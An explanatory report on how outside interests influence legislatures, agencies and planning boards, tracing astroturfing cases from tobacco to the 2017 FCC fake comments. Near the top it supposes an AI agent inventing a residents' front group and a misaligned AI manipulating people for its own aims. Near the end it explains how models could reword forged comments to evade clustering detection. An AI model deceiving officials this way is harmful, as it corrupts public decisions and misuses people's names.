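# Using AI to influence legislation and zoning through lobbying, astroturfing and human intermediaries

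## How outside interests reach lawmakers, regulators and planning boards

People outside government have a lot at stake in its decisions, such as whether to tax a product, how much a power plant may emit, or whether a field may become a warehouse. They have always tried to influence these decisions by hiring professionals to talk to officials and asking the public to write in, and some fake letters from the public. Artificial intelligence matters here because much of this work is writing text, sorting names and sending messages. A language model, a program that produces text on request, now does the writing for almost nothing.

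Whether easily produced letters can change a decision depends on who reads them and what the law requires those readers to do. Legislatures, agencies that write regulations, and local boards that rule on building projects differ considerably in these respects.

### A legislature

Elected members decide by vote, and outside interests try to influence them through paid advocates, letters and calls from constituents, and testimony at committee hearings. None of this binds them. A single letter may persuade a senator who has ignored thousands of others, and she doesn't have to explain her decision in writing. American law protects the right to send such letters. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which analyses legal questions for Congress, traces that protection to the First Amendment right to petition the government. The Supreme Court relied on this right in 1961 when it refused to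 apply antitrust law to companies that had lobbied together.

The number of letters a legislator receives matters to her only as far as she thinks it reveals something about her voters. This makes forgery tempting, because she values a letter only as evidence that a real constituent cares about the issue.

### An agency writing a rule

Agencies have less freedom. Congress often legislates in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the detail by regulation. For most such rules the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, considers the relevant material in them and explains the final rule. Agency officials make the decision, but courts can review it. As ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains, judges require an agency to show that it considered and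 answered any comment that raises a significant issue. (ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.)

Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm, advises would-be objectors that an agency must respond to each distinct argument but not to each comment, and need not give an argument more weight because many commenters repeated it. Form letters sent in bulk are therefore generally irrelevant to a later lawsuit, but a single original comment can be very relevant because it may expose a flaw in the agency's reasoning. A litigant can later attack that flaw as "arbitrary and capricious", the standard courts use to throw out badly reasoned rules.

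The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* gives the public the same advice. It says, "The comment process is not a vote", and rates one well-supported comment above a thousand form letters. Brookings' *How to Effectively Comment on Regulations* (2018) adds that agencies must review everything they receive but may group identical letters into a single category.

Sponsors send a million comments partly because agencies respond to more than the legal rule. An agency's leaders answer to a president and to Congress, and a sponsor can quote a large number to both. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges in its tips that public support or opposition may help guide important policies. ACUS expressly left open what consideration, if any, the count deserves, and a writer for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, has argued that agencies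 should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of preference. The same writer notes that the 2014 Clean Power Plan drew over 4 million comments. The 2017 net neutrality docket drew about five times as many. Handling so many comments also takes staff time. ACUS warns that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments can all delay a rule if an agency handles them badly, and the delay itself may benefit the rule's opponents.

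ACUS treated those categories separately. A mass comment campaign, an organised effort to send an agency many similar comments, may be honest, and ACUS did not want to discourage wide participation. For machine-written comments, the Act opens the process to "interested persons", and it is unclear whether that covers text that no person composed. ACUS advised agencies to flag such comments where feasible, but acknowledged that agencies may struggle to tell them from human ones. California enacted new limits on machine participation in 2026.

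### A local board deciding on a building

Local rules on what can be built where are called "zoning" in the United States and "planning" in Britain. American procedure varies by state and town, but changing the zoning map usually requires a vote by an elected council or county board after a public hearing. England has a national framework, so the legal weight of public opinion is easier to state there.

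An English council must decide in line with its development plan, the published policy for the area, unless "material considerations" point the other way. According to the government's guidance *Determining a planning application*, the courts have generally confined these to land use in the public interest, which excludes a neighbour's worry about the value of her house. Local opposition or support is not in itself a ground for a decision. Reading Borough Council's *Planning objections* states that the number of signatures on a petition or copies of a letter carries no weight, though the council can take account of any planning points they contain. As in federal rulemaking, a new point therefore carries more legal weight than another copy of an old one. Once a council has considered every material point, it decides how much weight to give each, and judges will not interfere unless the result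 is unreasonable.

The number of objections could, however, affect who made the decision. According to Guildford Borough Council, professional planning officers nearly always decided, but a lot of objections could bring in local councillors. If the councillors then disagreed with the officer's recommendation, the planning committee had to decide. This gave campaigners who could not persuade an officer on the merits a reason to collect signatures.

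New national rules largely removed that reason on 31 October 2026. Lester Aldridge, a law firm, explains in *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) that officers now decide by default. Small schemes, such as a house extension or up to nine homes on a site under half a hectare, cannot go to committee merely because they are controversial. A larger application can go there only if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree that it raises an issue of local significance or a significant planning matter. The practical change is limited because officers already made about 96 percent of decisions, according to Mondaq's *The National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions*, but the remaining few percent include the contested cases. The Local Government Association objects in *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* that the scheme risks eroding the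 democratic role of committees. A large number of letters no longer sends an application to committee automatically, though it may still help to persuade the nominated officer and councillor that a case is significant.

### Where honest mobilisation ends

Suppose a logistics firm owns a field on the edge of an American town and wants the council to rezone it for a warehouse. The firm's lawyer meets a councillor to argue for the change. This is *lobbying*, which means direct contact with officials, on behalf of an interest, to change a law, rule or decision. The firm then emails its drivers and suppliers, identifies itself, and asks those who support the rezoning to write to the council, with a draft letter attached. Getting members of the public to contact officials on behalf of an interest is *grassroots lobbying*. The council may receive two hundred near-identical letters, but nobody has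 deceived it, because the senders are real people who agree with what they signed and the firm has not hidden its part.

Now the firm sets up "Neighbours for Local Jobs", pays for the website, writes the press statements and keeps its own name off all of it. The new organisation is a *front group*, which presents itself as independent while a sponsor directs or funds it. The campaign has become *astroturfing* (after a brand of artificial grass), which means making a campaign run by a hidden sponsor look like spontaneous public opinion. It is astroturfing even if every resident who signs is real and sincere, because the council believes that neighbours organised the campaign when a company did.

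Signatures come in slowly, so a contractor sends letters in the names of residents who never agreed. This is *false attribution*, which deceives officials about who is speaking as well as who the sponsor is. ACUS notes that in federal rulemaking it can harm the people whose names are used and may lead to prosecution under state or federal law. The firm also pays a local man to speak at the hearing as an ordinary resident. He is a *human intermediary*, a person paid or persuaded to sign, speak, appear or act for a hidden principal. The lawyer who met the councillor was also paid by the firm, but she doesn't fit this definition because the councillor knew whom she represented.

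A leaflet falsely attributed to the neighbours is deceptive whether or not any statute forbids it. An unsigned leaflet in favour of the warehouse, however, would have a fair claim to legal protection, because American law has long protected anonymous political writing. In 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required campaign leaflets to carry their authors' names and addresses.

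### What lobbyists must register

A public register of lobbyists can expose hidden sponsors. Congress first required lobbyists to disclose their work in 1946, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 sets the present rules. They cover only federal lobbying, so they don't apply to the warehouse firm's dealings with the town council.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a listed executive official, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, regulations, federal contracts or nominations. Under the statutory text on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one such contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Registration is due within 45 days. The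 *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, exempts a lobbying firm from registering for a client if its lobbying income from that client is $3,500 or less a quarter. It also exempts an organisation with its own lobbyists if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. The Clerk and the Secretary keep the register, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the law.

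These definitions leave out much of the activity this report covers. The Act excludes material distributed to the public, testimony before a congressional committee and written comments filed in a public proceeding. Grassroots lobbying alone does not trigger registration either. According to the Congressional Research Service, an organisation that only urges the public to write to Congress need not register, and neither must a firm that only runs such campaigns for clients, however much they pay. But an organisation that is already registered may have to disclose, in general terms, grassroots work that supports its direct contacts.

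Congress knowingly left this gap. A 2007 Senate bill would have required firms to register if clients paid them more than a set amount to stir up the public, but senators voted 55 to 43 to strike the provision, and the reform passed without it. The Congressional Research Service concluded that a narrow law that only required disclosure from paid organisers would likely survive a general constitutional challenge, as comparable state laws had, although a group whose members faced harassment might still win an exemption. Some states require more disclosure. The law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns* reports that spending above $5,000 on grassroots work can trigger reporting in New York and California.

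The federal thresholds are also based on hours and spending, and AI reduces both. An employee with other duties who leaves the research and drafting to software might stay under the 20 percent threshold, and her employer under the $16,000 threshold, while they reach more officials than before. This is an inference from the wording of the law, not a documented practice.

### What a campaign has to obtain

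Every campaign of this kind needs some mixture of five inputs: text, names, delivery, access to officials, and people in the room.

AI plausibly saves the most work in reading and writing text. Some agencies use software that groups identical or nearly identical comments, but a language model can word each letter differently so that one campaign looks like many separate opinions. This has no legal benefit, since the agency still has only one argument to answer. A model is more useful legally when it reads a long proposal closely and finds an objection nobody else has raised, because the agency may then have to respond to it.

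Supporters' names are harder for an honest campaign to get, because each person has to agree. AI should make recruitment cheaper, since it can choose whom to approach and write a different appeal to each person. A dishonest campaign can take names from a list without asking, and has never needed AI to do so.

Organisers can already submit comments in bulk through an interface on Regulations.gov, the federal comment site. The site also has a check that a commenter is human, but the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) notes that this does not establish who the person is. Clients can use commercial software called *advocacy platforms* both to recruit people and to send messages to officials in their names.

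Software can brief a lobbyist before a call, but it lacks the access she may have from working in a lawmaker's office. The federal lobbying guidance gives the example of a former chief of staff who telephones the member of Congress she once worked for and asks only about the status of a bill. The guidance presumes that her client expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member, because of who she is.

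Opportunities to speak at a hearing are even more limited. Slough Borough Council's *Scheme of delegation for planning decisions* gives all the objectors to an application four minutes of speaking time between them, however many letters are sent. An AI system cannot attend in person, so it makes this form of influence cheaper only if it can find and pay people to attend.

### Who is doing the influencing

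The same campaign can originate in different ways. In the simplest case, an *operator* (the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and sets its task) uses AI as a tool. For example, if a warehouse firm's publicist decides to invent a residents' group and has a language model write its letters, she came up with the plan and is to blame for it.

An *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as email or payments, complicates this. The firm might tell an agent to get the rezoning approved without saying how. If the agent then creates the residents' group because that looks effective, the task was legitimate and no human chose the deception, but the operator chose to assign the task without limits.

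The remaining possibility is a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. Such a system might try to get the building for a purpose of its own, using the firm, the residents and the council to do so. The clerk could not tell from the letters which of these possibilities she was dealing with. To find out, an investigator would need the operator's instructions and a record of what the system did with them.

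## Industry campaigns before AI: tobacco, coal and a New Orleans power plant

American companies paid for letters, supporters and crowds decades before language models could write letters. In *Grassroots for Hire*, the sociologist Edward Walker studied the consultants who sell this kind of grassroots lobbying.

In an interview with Henry Farrell, Walker dated the trade to the 1970s, when citizen groups had multiplied and companies facing new regulation paid consultants to copy the groups' methods. By the time of the interview, nearly 40 percent of the Fortune 500 appeared on the consultants' client lists. Government agencies made up about 7 percent of clients, mostly local ones such as water districts that wanted more federal money.

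Being on a consultant's client list is not evidence of deceit. Much of the work is ordinary campaigning, such as finding people who already agree and studying the opposition. Some tactics are less usual, such as the "intercept", in which the consultant stages a meeting with a legislator so that it looks accidental. Walker counts a campaign as astroturfing if it hides its sponsor, relies on heavy inducements such as pay, or uses forgery or misrepresentation. His example of a hidden sponsor is Working Families for Wal-Mart, a front group from about 2005. Wal-Mart was its only funder, but the group misrepresented the company's role.

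Walker thinks such tactics are usually a mistake. Watchdogs and rival interests often expose them, and the client ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. He advises clients to find people who have their own reasons to care, and to disclose who is paying. Known cases can't show how often deception works, though, because they exclude campaigns that nobody exposed. Walker also acknowledges that astroturfing sometimes succeeds without persuading anyone. A politician who already favours a company can point to the letters and claim to be following her constituents.

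### The National Smokers Alliance

In 1993 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, which created the National Smokers Alliance. The Alliance operated across the United States from 1994 to 1999 with tobacco industry money. It opposed smoking bans, tighter regulation and higher tobacco taxes, and presented itself as a movement of ordinary adult smokers.

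Some of its members were certainly real. The talk show host Morton Downey Jr. belonged to it until 1996, when a lung cancer diagnosis turned him against smoking. Many smokers disliked smoking bans without any company's prompting. The deception was about who had organised them and who was paying.

Cigarette companies had reason to want smokers' rights groups because legislators discount what a company says about smoking bans when they know it sells cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a guide to the industry's methods, explains that these groups also give the industry a standing network it can mobilise whenever a new restriction comes up. The sponsor pays to recruit each supporter once and can then call on them repeatedly.

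Philip Morris also used other businesses to make its case. *Hiding in the Shadows* examines how the company fought rules in Massachusetts that would have made it disclose the ingredients of its cigarettes. The company worked through trade associations and other firms so that the opposition looked local and broad. It polled the public on which industries it could most effectively bring into the fight, then presented the ingredient rules as part of a wider conflict that threatened those industries too. The campaign was harder to dismiss than a forged letter would have been, because the allies were real and may well have believed what they said.

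### Forged letters on the 2009 climate bill

In June 2009 the House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission allowances. The vote was expected to be close, and the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a trade association whose funders included Peabody Coal, Arch Coal and the Southern Company, wanted to influence it. *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), from the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, contains the sworn testimony of the people who ran the coalition's campaign.

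The coal group's main grassroots consultant was the Hawthorn Group, a public affairs firm in Virginia, which it paid more than $7 million in 2008 and nearly $3 million in the first half of 2009. Around 10 June, Hawthorn hired a smaller firm, Bonner & Associates, for $43,500 to find veterans', minority and seniors' organisations in seven congressional districts that would write to their representatives. Hawthorn didn't want many letters, and an email to Bonner suggested about five per district.

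One of the temporary staff Bonner hired started on 12 June and on his first day forged five letters from the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organisation, inventing names for the branch's officers. He forged more over the next few days, and Bonner sent the letters to Congress without checking them.

Bonner delivered 58 letters. The firm admitted that 12 were false, and the coal group's lawyers doubted another two but accepted the remaining 44 as genuine. The contract price works out at $750 a letter, though the coal group later refused to pay it. That price was almost entirely for the name of a respected local organisation, since Bonner's callers sent a prepared text to any group that showed interest.

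The forger chose such names with some care. Besides the NAACP, he used Creciendo Juntos (a network serving Hispanic residents of Charlottesville), two local seniors' organisations and an American Legion post. To impersonate the American Association of University Women, he used a defunct branch, one member's home address and the name of another member who had died. The letters expressed concern about the cost of electricity, and Lisa Maatz, who testified for the association, pointed out that these groups' members would be the most frightened by rising bills. The choice also fits Walker's account to Farrell that consultants often recruit minority groups as tokens to make a client's support look broad.

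Even the 44 genuine letters are open to some doubt. DeSmog's *Bonner & Associates Coached Employees To Lie To Generate Letters to Congress* reports that callers' talking points had them say they were working with seniors' or veterans' groups, when they were working for the coal industry. The talking points also included a question about what would happen if the listener's utility bill doubled. Jack Bonner, the firm's founder, testified that he wasn't sure whether his staff had used them. Steve Miller, the coal group's president, denied that his organisation had ever claimed rates would double. If callers did use the talking points, some organisations freely signed letters after being misled about who was asking and why.

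The forgeries came to light inside Bonner before the vote. Members of Congress heard about them only afterwards.

| Date in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 or 23 June | Bonner discovers the forgeries and fires the temporary worker |
| 24 June, evening | Hawthorn tells a vice president of the coal group |
| 25 June, morning | Miller, the coal group's president, learns of them |
| 26 June | The House narrowly passes the bill |
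| 29 June | Bonner tells the vice president of the Charlottesville NAACP |
| 1 July | Bonner first tries to reach two of the three members who received forgeries |
| 13 July | Bonner speaks to the staff of those two members |
| 31 July | The NAACP's Washington office hears of it from reporters |
| Early August | The University Women's national office finds a newspaper story online |

Grist (2009) found the crucial date, 24 June, in a background document that the coal group had released. The parties agree on most of these dates but disagree about the motive for the silence. Miller testified that he had ordered Bonner, through Hawthorn, to notify everyone immediately, and had trusted the firm to do it. But he set no deadline and never checked. He also didn't tell the lobbyists he had working in Congress that week.

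Edward Markey, who chaired the committee and had co-written the bill, argued that the coal group had stayed quiet because it wanted "no" votes. He produced an email in which Hawthorn considered dropping a member from the target list who would probably vote "no" anyway. Miller replied that his group had never opposed the bill and only sought changes, mainly a limit on the price of allowances. The email is good evidence that Hawthorn, at least, wanted "no" votes, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose to hide the forgeries until after the vote.

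There is also no sign that the forgeries changed the result. Tom Perriello, the Virginia congressman who received most of the letters discussed at the hearing, supported the bill. He said it was naive to think he wouldn't find out, because he regularly called groups like these to ask their views.

Bonner contacted Creciendo Juntos to admit that an employee had faked its letter, and a member of the network's executive committee wrote to Perriello. His staff then searched their mail again, noticed similar wording in other letters, and found the five NAACP forgeries. If a language model had reworded each letter, the staff would not have had that clue, but Creciendo Juntos could still have denied writing the one sent in its name.

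The organizations involved imposed most of the penalties themselves. The coal group's board reprimanded and fined three executives, including Miller. Bonner referred the temporary worker to the US Attorney's Office but did not discipline any permanent employees. Markey complained of millions of dollars in unreported "shadow lobbying". Miller answered that his group reported its direct lobbying every quarter and its grassroots spending on its annual tax return, as the law required. Bonner described his business as "a grassroots firm, not a lobbying firm". Two years earlier, Congress had declined to make such firms register.

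### Paid supporters in New Orleans

Eight years later the Hawthorn Group was involved in another scandal. Entergy New Orleans, the city's electric utility, needed the city council's permission to build a $210 million gas-fired power plant in the east of the city. Opponents argued that the company could upgrade its transmission lines for a fraction of the price and still solve the problem it described. They also objected that the plant would pollute an area where many Vietnamese and African American residents live, according to the local radio station WWNO (2018).

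Entergy approached Hawthorn in August 2017. When the affair became public, pv magazine's *Investigation ties Entergy money to actors paid to boo solar* (2018) pointed out that Hawthorn's subcontractor had forged the 2009 letters. A Ms. Hammelman had given Congress Hawthorn's account of the forgeries, and a Suzanne Hammelman handled the firm's work in New Orleans.

The fullest account of that work comes from two investigators the council appointed, the former federal prosecutor Matthew Coman and the retired judge Calvin Johnson. Coman and Johnson (2018), in *Independent External Investigation*, found that Entergy and Hawthorn had discussed using "cut outs", go-betweens who hide whom they work for, from their first contact on the project. By September, Entergy wanted a crowd for a public hearing on 16 October. On 18 September, Hammelman asked for a price from Crowds on Demand, a Californian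 company that supplies people for events, and told it that "the client CANNOT be disclosed". The company quoted $6,500 for ten speakers. The same day, Hammelman offered Entergy ten supporters "to sign in and speak" for the same price.

She warned that Hawthorn did not generally recommend this kind of effort on its own and would not suggest doing it more than once, because people would ask who the supporters were and who had brought them. Entergy accepted the plan the next day. Two weeks later Charles Rice, the president of Entergy New Orleans, texted his communications manager that "this is war" and that he would pay for more people if Hawthorn could get them. Hawthorn raised the planned turnout from 50 to 75, and the price rose from $23,000 to $29,000.

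The Lens' *Actors were paid to support Entergy's power plant*, an investigation by a New Orleans news site, describes how Crowds on Demand recruited the actors. It draws on interviews with three of them and screenshots of messages they received. A recruiter advertised the work on Facebook, and word spread through the local film industry. One actor thought he was going to appear in a commercial. The recruiter offered $60 to sit through the hearing in an orange T-shirt and up to $200 to speak. Applicants for speaking parts sent in a video of themselves giving a short persuasive speech on any subject. Those who passed chose from more than 30 talking points, which the recruiter combined into a script. He also had them sign non-disclosure agreements.

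The organisers told the actors to arrive early and fill the room, and once it was full, staff turned away residents who came later. Of the 99 people who handed in speaker cards, 47 supported the plant, 32 opposed it and 20 gave no position. Entergy had also brought employees, retirees and union members who wanted the plant, so not all of the 47 were actors. Hawthorn supplied more people for a committee meeting in February 2018. WWNO reported that Crowds on Demand paid about 100 people to attend, and The Lens found that Hawthorn had billed about $55,000 for the two meetings.

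The actors received little of that money. At the rates they described, paying 75 people in October, including ten speakers, would have cost about $6,000, a fifth of the $29,000 price. Some of the rest paid for shirts, and most of it presumably went to the recruiters and the two firms. An organiser who could hire people directly through software would avoid much of that expense.

Danil Faust, a candidate for the state legislature, was among those locked out on the first evening. When he got in, he saw a close friend in an orange shirt, who put a finger to his lips. Faust later persuaded the friend to explain, and announced at the February meeting that someone he knew had received $60 to support the plant. WGNO, a local television station, noted that several speakers had used the same odd phrases from their scripts, such as "cascading outages" and "brain-eating amoeba". In March Entergy asked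 Hawthorn about the allegations, and Hawthorn replied that the evidence came from one person who was delusional or lying. The Lens published its story in May.

### What Entergy knew, and why the plant kept its approval

A week after that story, Entergy's *Report of Investigation* (2018) acknowledged that Crowds on Demand had paid people to attend and speak. It denied that anyone at Entergy had authorised the payments or known about them. The company said that Hawthorn had promised real supporters with their own reasons for wanting the plant, and had then hired Crowds on Demand without the written approval its contract required. Hawthorn agreed that nobody at Entergy had known of the subcontract.

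Coman and Johnson concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" that people were being paid, or might be. The evidence fits this finding better than the stronger claim that its executives knew. Rice's offer to pay for more people could mean paying Hawthorn to recruit them. But Entergy had received a price per batch of speakers, a warning that people would ask awkward questions, and an early suggestion to use cut-outs. Within a week of the October hearing, its staff were discussing social media claims that it had paid for the crowd, and it then ordered another crowd. In April 2018 its communications manager asked colleagues to reissue a contract document without a sentence saying that talking points and testimony would be vetted. The investigators also complained that Entergy had withheld documents, so their record was incomplete.

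The Associated Press (2018) reported on 31 October that the council was considering a $5 million fine, subject to 30 days of public comment. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities, states in *Entergy Leaves Questions Unanswered in Paid Actor Scandal* that the council did fine the company that amount, partly because the company had not cooperated fully. Since May 2018, The Lens reported, the council had required speakers at its meetings to disclose any compensation.

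The council did not withdraw its approval of the plant, which it had granted by six votes to one on 8 March. Entergy defended that vote by citing the city's code, under which the council may not base its decision in a contested case of this kind on anything members of the public say at an open hearing. The council had to rely on the formal record, which Entergy described as thousands of pages of expert testimony and exhibits and a week-long evidentiary hearing. By this reasoning, false public comments could not have made the decision legally invalid.

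By the same reasoning, the actors were a waste of money unless Entergy wanted them for a political purpose. The recruiter's explanation suggests that it did. He told one actor that the council already supported the plant and that the crowd was mostly there to show that citizens didn't mind. This is the sort of cover Walker describes, in which a crowd makes an unpopular vote easier to defend.

It is hard to say whether the council needed the appearance of public support to approve the plant. Entergy paid for no supporters at the final meeting in March, and opponents dominated the room, but the council still approved the plant easily. But the paid supporters had attended the February meeting, where a committee voted four to one to recommend approval. Susan Guidry, who cast the vote against, believed they had had a "phenomenal impact on public opinion", though she didn't say how she had measured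 it.

The residents who could not get into the meetings had a better legal argument, because they could show that they had lost something. Each actor had not only given a false impression but also taken one of a limited number of seats, whereas a forged letter to a congressional office doesn't keep a real one out in the same way. Opponents of the plant sued the council under Louisiana's open meetings law. Earthjustice, which litigated the case, reports in *Judge Sides With New Orleans Residents in Fight Against Dirty Gas Plant* that a judge ruled for the residents more than a year after The Lens broke the story.

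### How subcontracting protects a sponsor

Perriello told the House Select Committee that six or seven layers often separate the sponsor of such a campaign from the person who forges a letter. He thought that some of the people in between were honest and had no idea what was going on. Someone at the top orders a result, such as five letters per district or 75 people in a hearing room, and each contractor passes the order down with less time and less money. The person at the bottom has to decide how to meet it. This arrangement is useful to a sponsor because everyone above that person can truthfully say they never asked for a forgery.

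Jack Bonner blamed a temporary worker, saying he was a "rogue" who had ignored the firm's instructions. Jim Sensenbrenner, the senior Republican on the committee, largely accepted this and gave Bonner credit for firing the man and taking no payment. But the worker had obtained five letters from a single NAACP branch on his first day, and nobody at the firm had asked how. Perriello, who had worked on war crimes prosecutions in West Africa, suggested the test that courts apply to commanders, which is whether they knew or should have known what their subordinates were doing, and Coman and Johnson used almost the same words in judging Entergy.

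That test makes deniability less useful, because a sponsor can fail it without having given any order. Warning signs that the sponsor ignored also count against it, and investigators can find them in its emails and texts. A contract offers less protection than it may seem to. Entergy's agreement with Hawthorn barred unapproved subcontractors, and Entergy cited that clause in its defence, but it could not use the clause to explain away the warning Hawthorn had sent before the first hearing. An operator who gives an AI agent an open-ended task is in a similar position, but has fewer intermediaries to blame.

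The layers also slowed the correction in 2009. Miller passed the job of warning Congress to Hawthorn, which passed it to Bonner. Bonner had the most to be embarrassed about, and its founder said the firm didn't know when the vote would take place. Miller's own lobbyists could have warned Congress by phone in minutes.

Both campaigns worked through layers of contractors, but they were still exposed through the people whose names were used or who were paid to attend. Creciendo Juntos could say that it had not written its letter, and a friend in the audience could recognize one of the actors. The coal campaign involved only about a dozen forged letters and the New Orleans campaign about 100 paid attendees, so a congressman's staff or a few reporters could check them by hand. Nobody could have checked the roughly twenty million comments on net neutrality in 2017 that way.

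## The 2017 net neutrality comments

In the spring of 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and internet companies, proposed to repeal its rules on *net neutrality*. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them more for faster delivery. The providers wanted the rules repealed, while polls showed substantial public support for keeping them. The FCC took comments from 27 April to 30 August and, according to Pew Research Center (2017), received 21.7 million electronically.

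The New York Attorney General's office began investigating while the comments were still arriving. Letitia James, who became Attorney General during the investigation, published the findings in May 2021 as *How U.S. Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*. The report found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, according to Law & Crime, which quotes it at length. Investigators traced most of the fakes to two sources but could not identify a third source, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021).

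| Who sent them | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | Repeal the rules | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | Keep the rules | Invented |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Keep the rules | Fake, many with foreign addresses |

Several outlets, including Fierce Network, attributed all 9.3 million fakes on the student's side to him, but 1.6 million of them are of unknown origin. Subtracting all the fakes leaves roughly 4 million comments that may be genuine, so the fakes outnumbered them by more than four to one.

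The student used automated software and made up the names and addresses, so he impersonated nobody. The industry's contractors falsely attributed comments to real people on a very large scale, including some who were dead.

### From the trade group to the stolen names

Broadband for America was a non-profit whose members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast. Several days before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, senior broadband executives circulated a document proposing a comment campaign, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Three large companies, which James did not name, supplied 79 percent of the campaign's money, and one of them supplied 47 percent.

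The group kept control of the campaign but ran it through other non-profits, including American Commitment and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. Their web pages let visitors send the FCC a comment against the rules, but few did. According to James's report, quoted in SlashGear's *Damning report says broadband industry behind huge Net Neutrality astroturfing*, the public overwhelmingly supported the rules, so the industry hired companies "to generate comments for a fee".

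Broadband for America's lobbying firm hired *lead generators*, firms that collect people's names and contact details and sell them to other businesses. Most of the comments were supposed to come from co-registration, in which a website offers visitors something like a gift card, a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product in exchange for a name and address. Other advertisers pay to put their own requests beside the offer. In this case the request was to join the campaign against net neutrality, and the lead generator would send the FCC a comment for each person who agreed. Ordinary online advertisements were supposed to supply the remaining fifth or so.

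Even if the contractors had done all this honestly, the comments would have been weak evidence of public opinion, because people had visited the websites to get a gift card. The industry's standards of consent were also open to question outside politics. In a later lawsuit, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office alleged that Fluent, the largest contractor in the FCC campaign, failed to make clear to people claiming its offers that they were agreeing to telemarketing calls.

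Nearly all the lead generators took names and addresses they already held and, without asking these people, told their clients that they had agreed to comment. Fluent supplied about 4.8 million comments this way. James's report, quoted in Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*, says the company "never asked a single person for their consent". ITPro reports that when people complained about comments in their names, Fluent allegedly lied to Broadband for America and fabricated web pages where it claimed to have asked them.

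Other contractors passed the job on, as in the earlier coal and power plant campaigns. Opt-Intelligence subcontracted to Fluent and to another intermediary, which subcontracted to several companies, including React2Media. At least one company in this network ran no co-registration sites. Gizmodo counts nine firms involved in the campaign.

BuzzFeed News' 2019 investigation *The New Way To Hack Democracy* had already traced one branch of the network. It found that Broadband for America had hired Century Strategies, the political strategist Ralph Reed's firm, which used a consultancy called Media Bridge. Media Bridge used LCX Digital, a small California advertising company. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment.

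According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the Attorney General's investigators found that none of the people whose names LCX used had agreed. LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest, about 100,000, from a batch it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

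Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that it would be false and defamatory to suggest that Reed or his firm had knowingly used people's names without permission. The lawyer said vendors had assured the firm that they checked their data. Media Bridge also denied fraud, pointing out that it had filed the comments openly and given the FCC its contact details. LCX did not respond.

### How investigators recognised the forgeries

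The people whose names the contractors had used were the first to notice. In Oregon, Sarah Reeves found a comment in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it appeared. She also found one in her own name that opposed net neutrality, although she strongly supported it. The FCC gave her no way to remove either comment. Within days of the first industry comments in May 2017, reporters were finding other people who said they had not written the comments filed in their names.

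In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao grouped the comments by similar wording, which revealed fraud on a scale that individual complaints could not show. He found 1.3 million comments that a computer had produced from a single template, swapping words and phrases so that each looked like a separate opinion. The text generation was primitive, and the same mistakes recurred. Many comments described President Obama's policy as "a exploitation of the open Internet".

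BuzzFeed News examined the names on the comments instead. The FCC had let organisations upload comments in bulk because it expected heavy traffic, and in many cases its records showed who had uploaded what. Media Bridge had uploaded 1.9 million, including Kao's 1.3 million. The reporters found 94 percent of the email addresses on Media Bridge's comments in a single data breach, compared with 50 percent or less for every other large uploader. Media Bridge replied that most Americans appear in breached databases, so a high match rate was a sign that the commenters were real people. But the comments and the breached file both included a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, and a spot check of 100 comments showed names and postal addresses copied exactly from the file, including one address with underscores instead of spaces.

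The recycled batch is even harder to explain innocently. Of some 100,000 people who had supposedly commented on television set-top boxes in 2016, 99.9 percent appeared again a year later as commenters on net neutrality. No honest campaign could reach almost all of them again, let alone persuade them. LCX's records for a Texas school-choice campaign were similarly implausible, with timestamps showing that Texans were as likely to sign a letter at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon. LCX had defended those letters as the product of online advertising, and a district attorney who looked into them closed the case without public findings.

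Schneier on Security (2021) argues that investigators detected the net neutrality fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI can now generate comments that seem genuine. This is right about the wording, since a language model could have written 1.3 million letters with no template for Kao to find. But it would not have concealed LCX's stolen addresses and reused batch or prevented complaints from people such as Reeves, because all of that evidence came from the names.

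Better software would have helped the student more. Nearly 8 million comments supporting the rules, most of them probably his, repeated the same sentence and listed disposable email addresses and streets that did not exist in the towns given. A program could now vary the sentence and choose plausible addresses. Because the names were invented, nobody would write in to disown the comments. An agency could catch them only by checking whether each commenter existed, and in 2019 the FCC admitted that it could not trace where the comments in its system came from.

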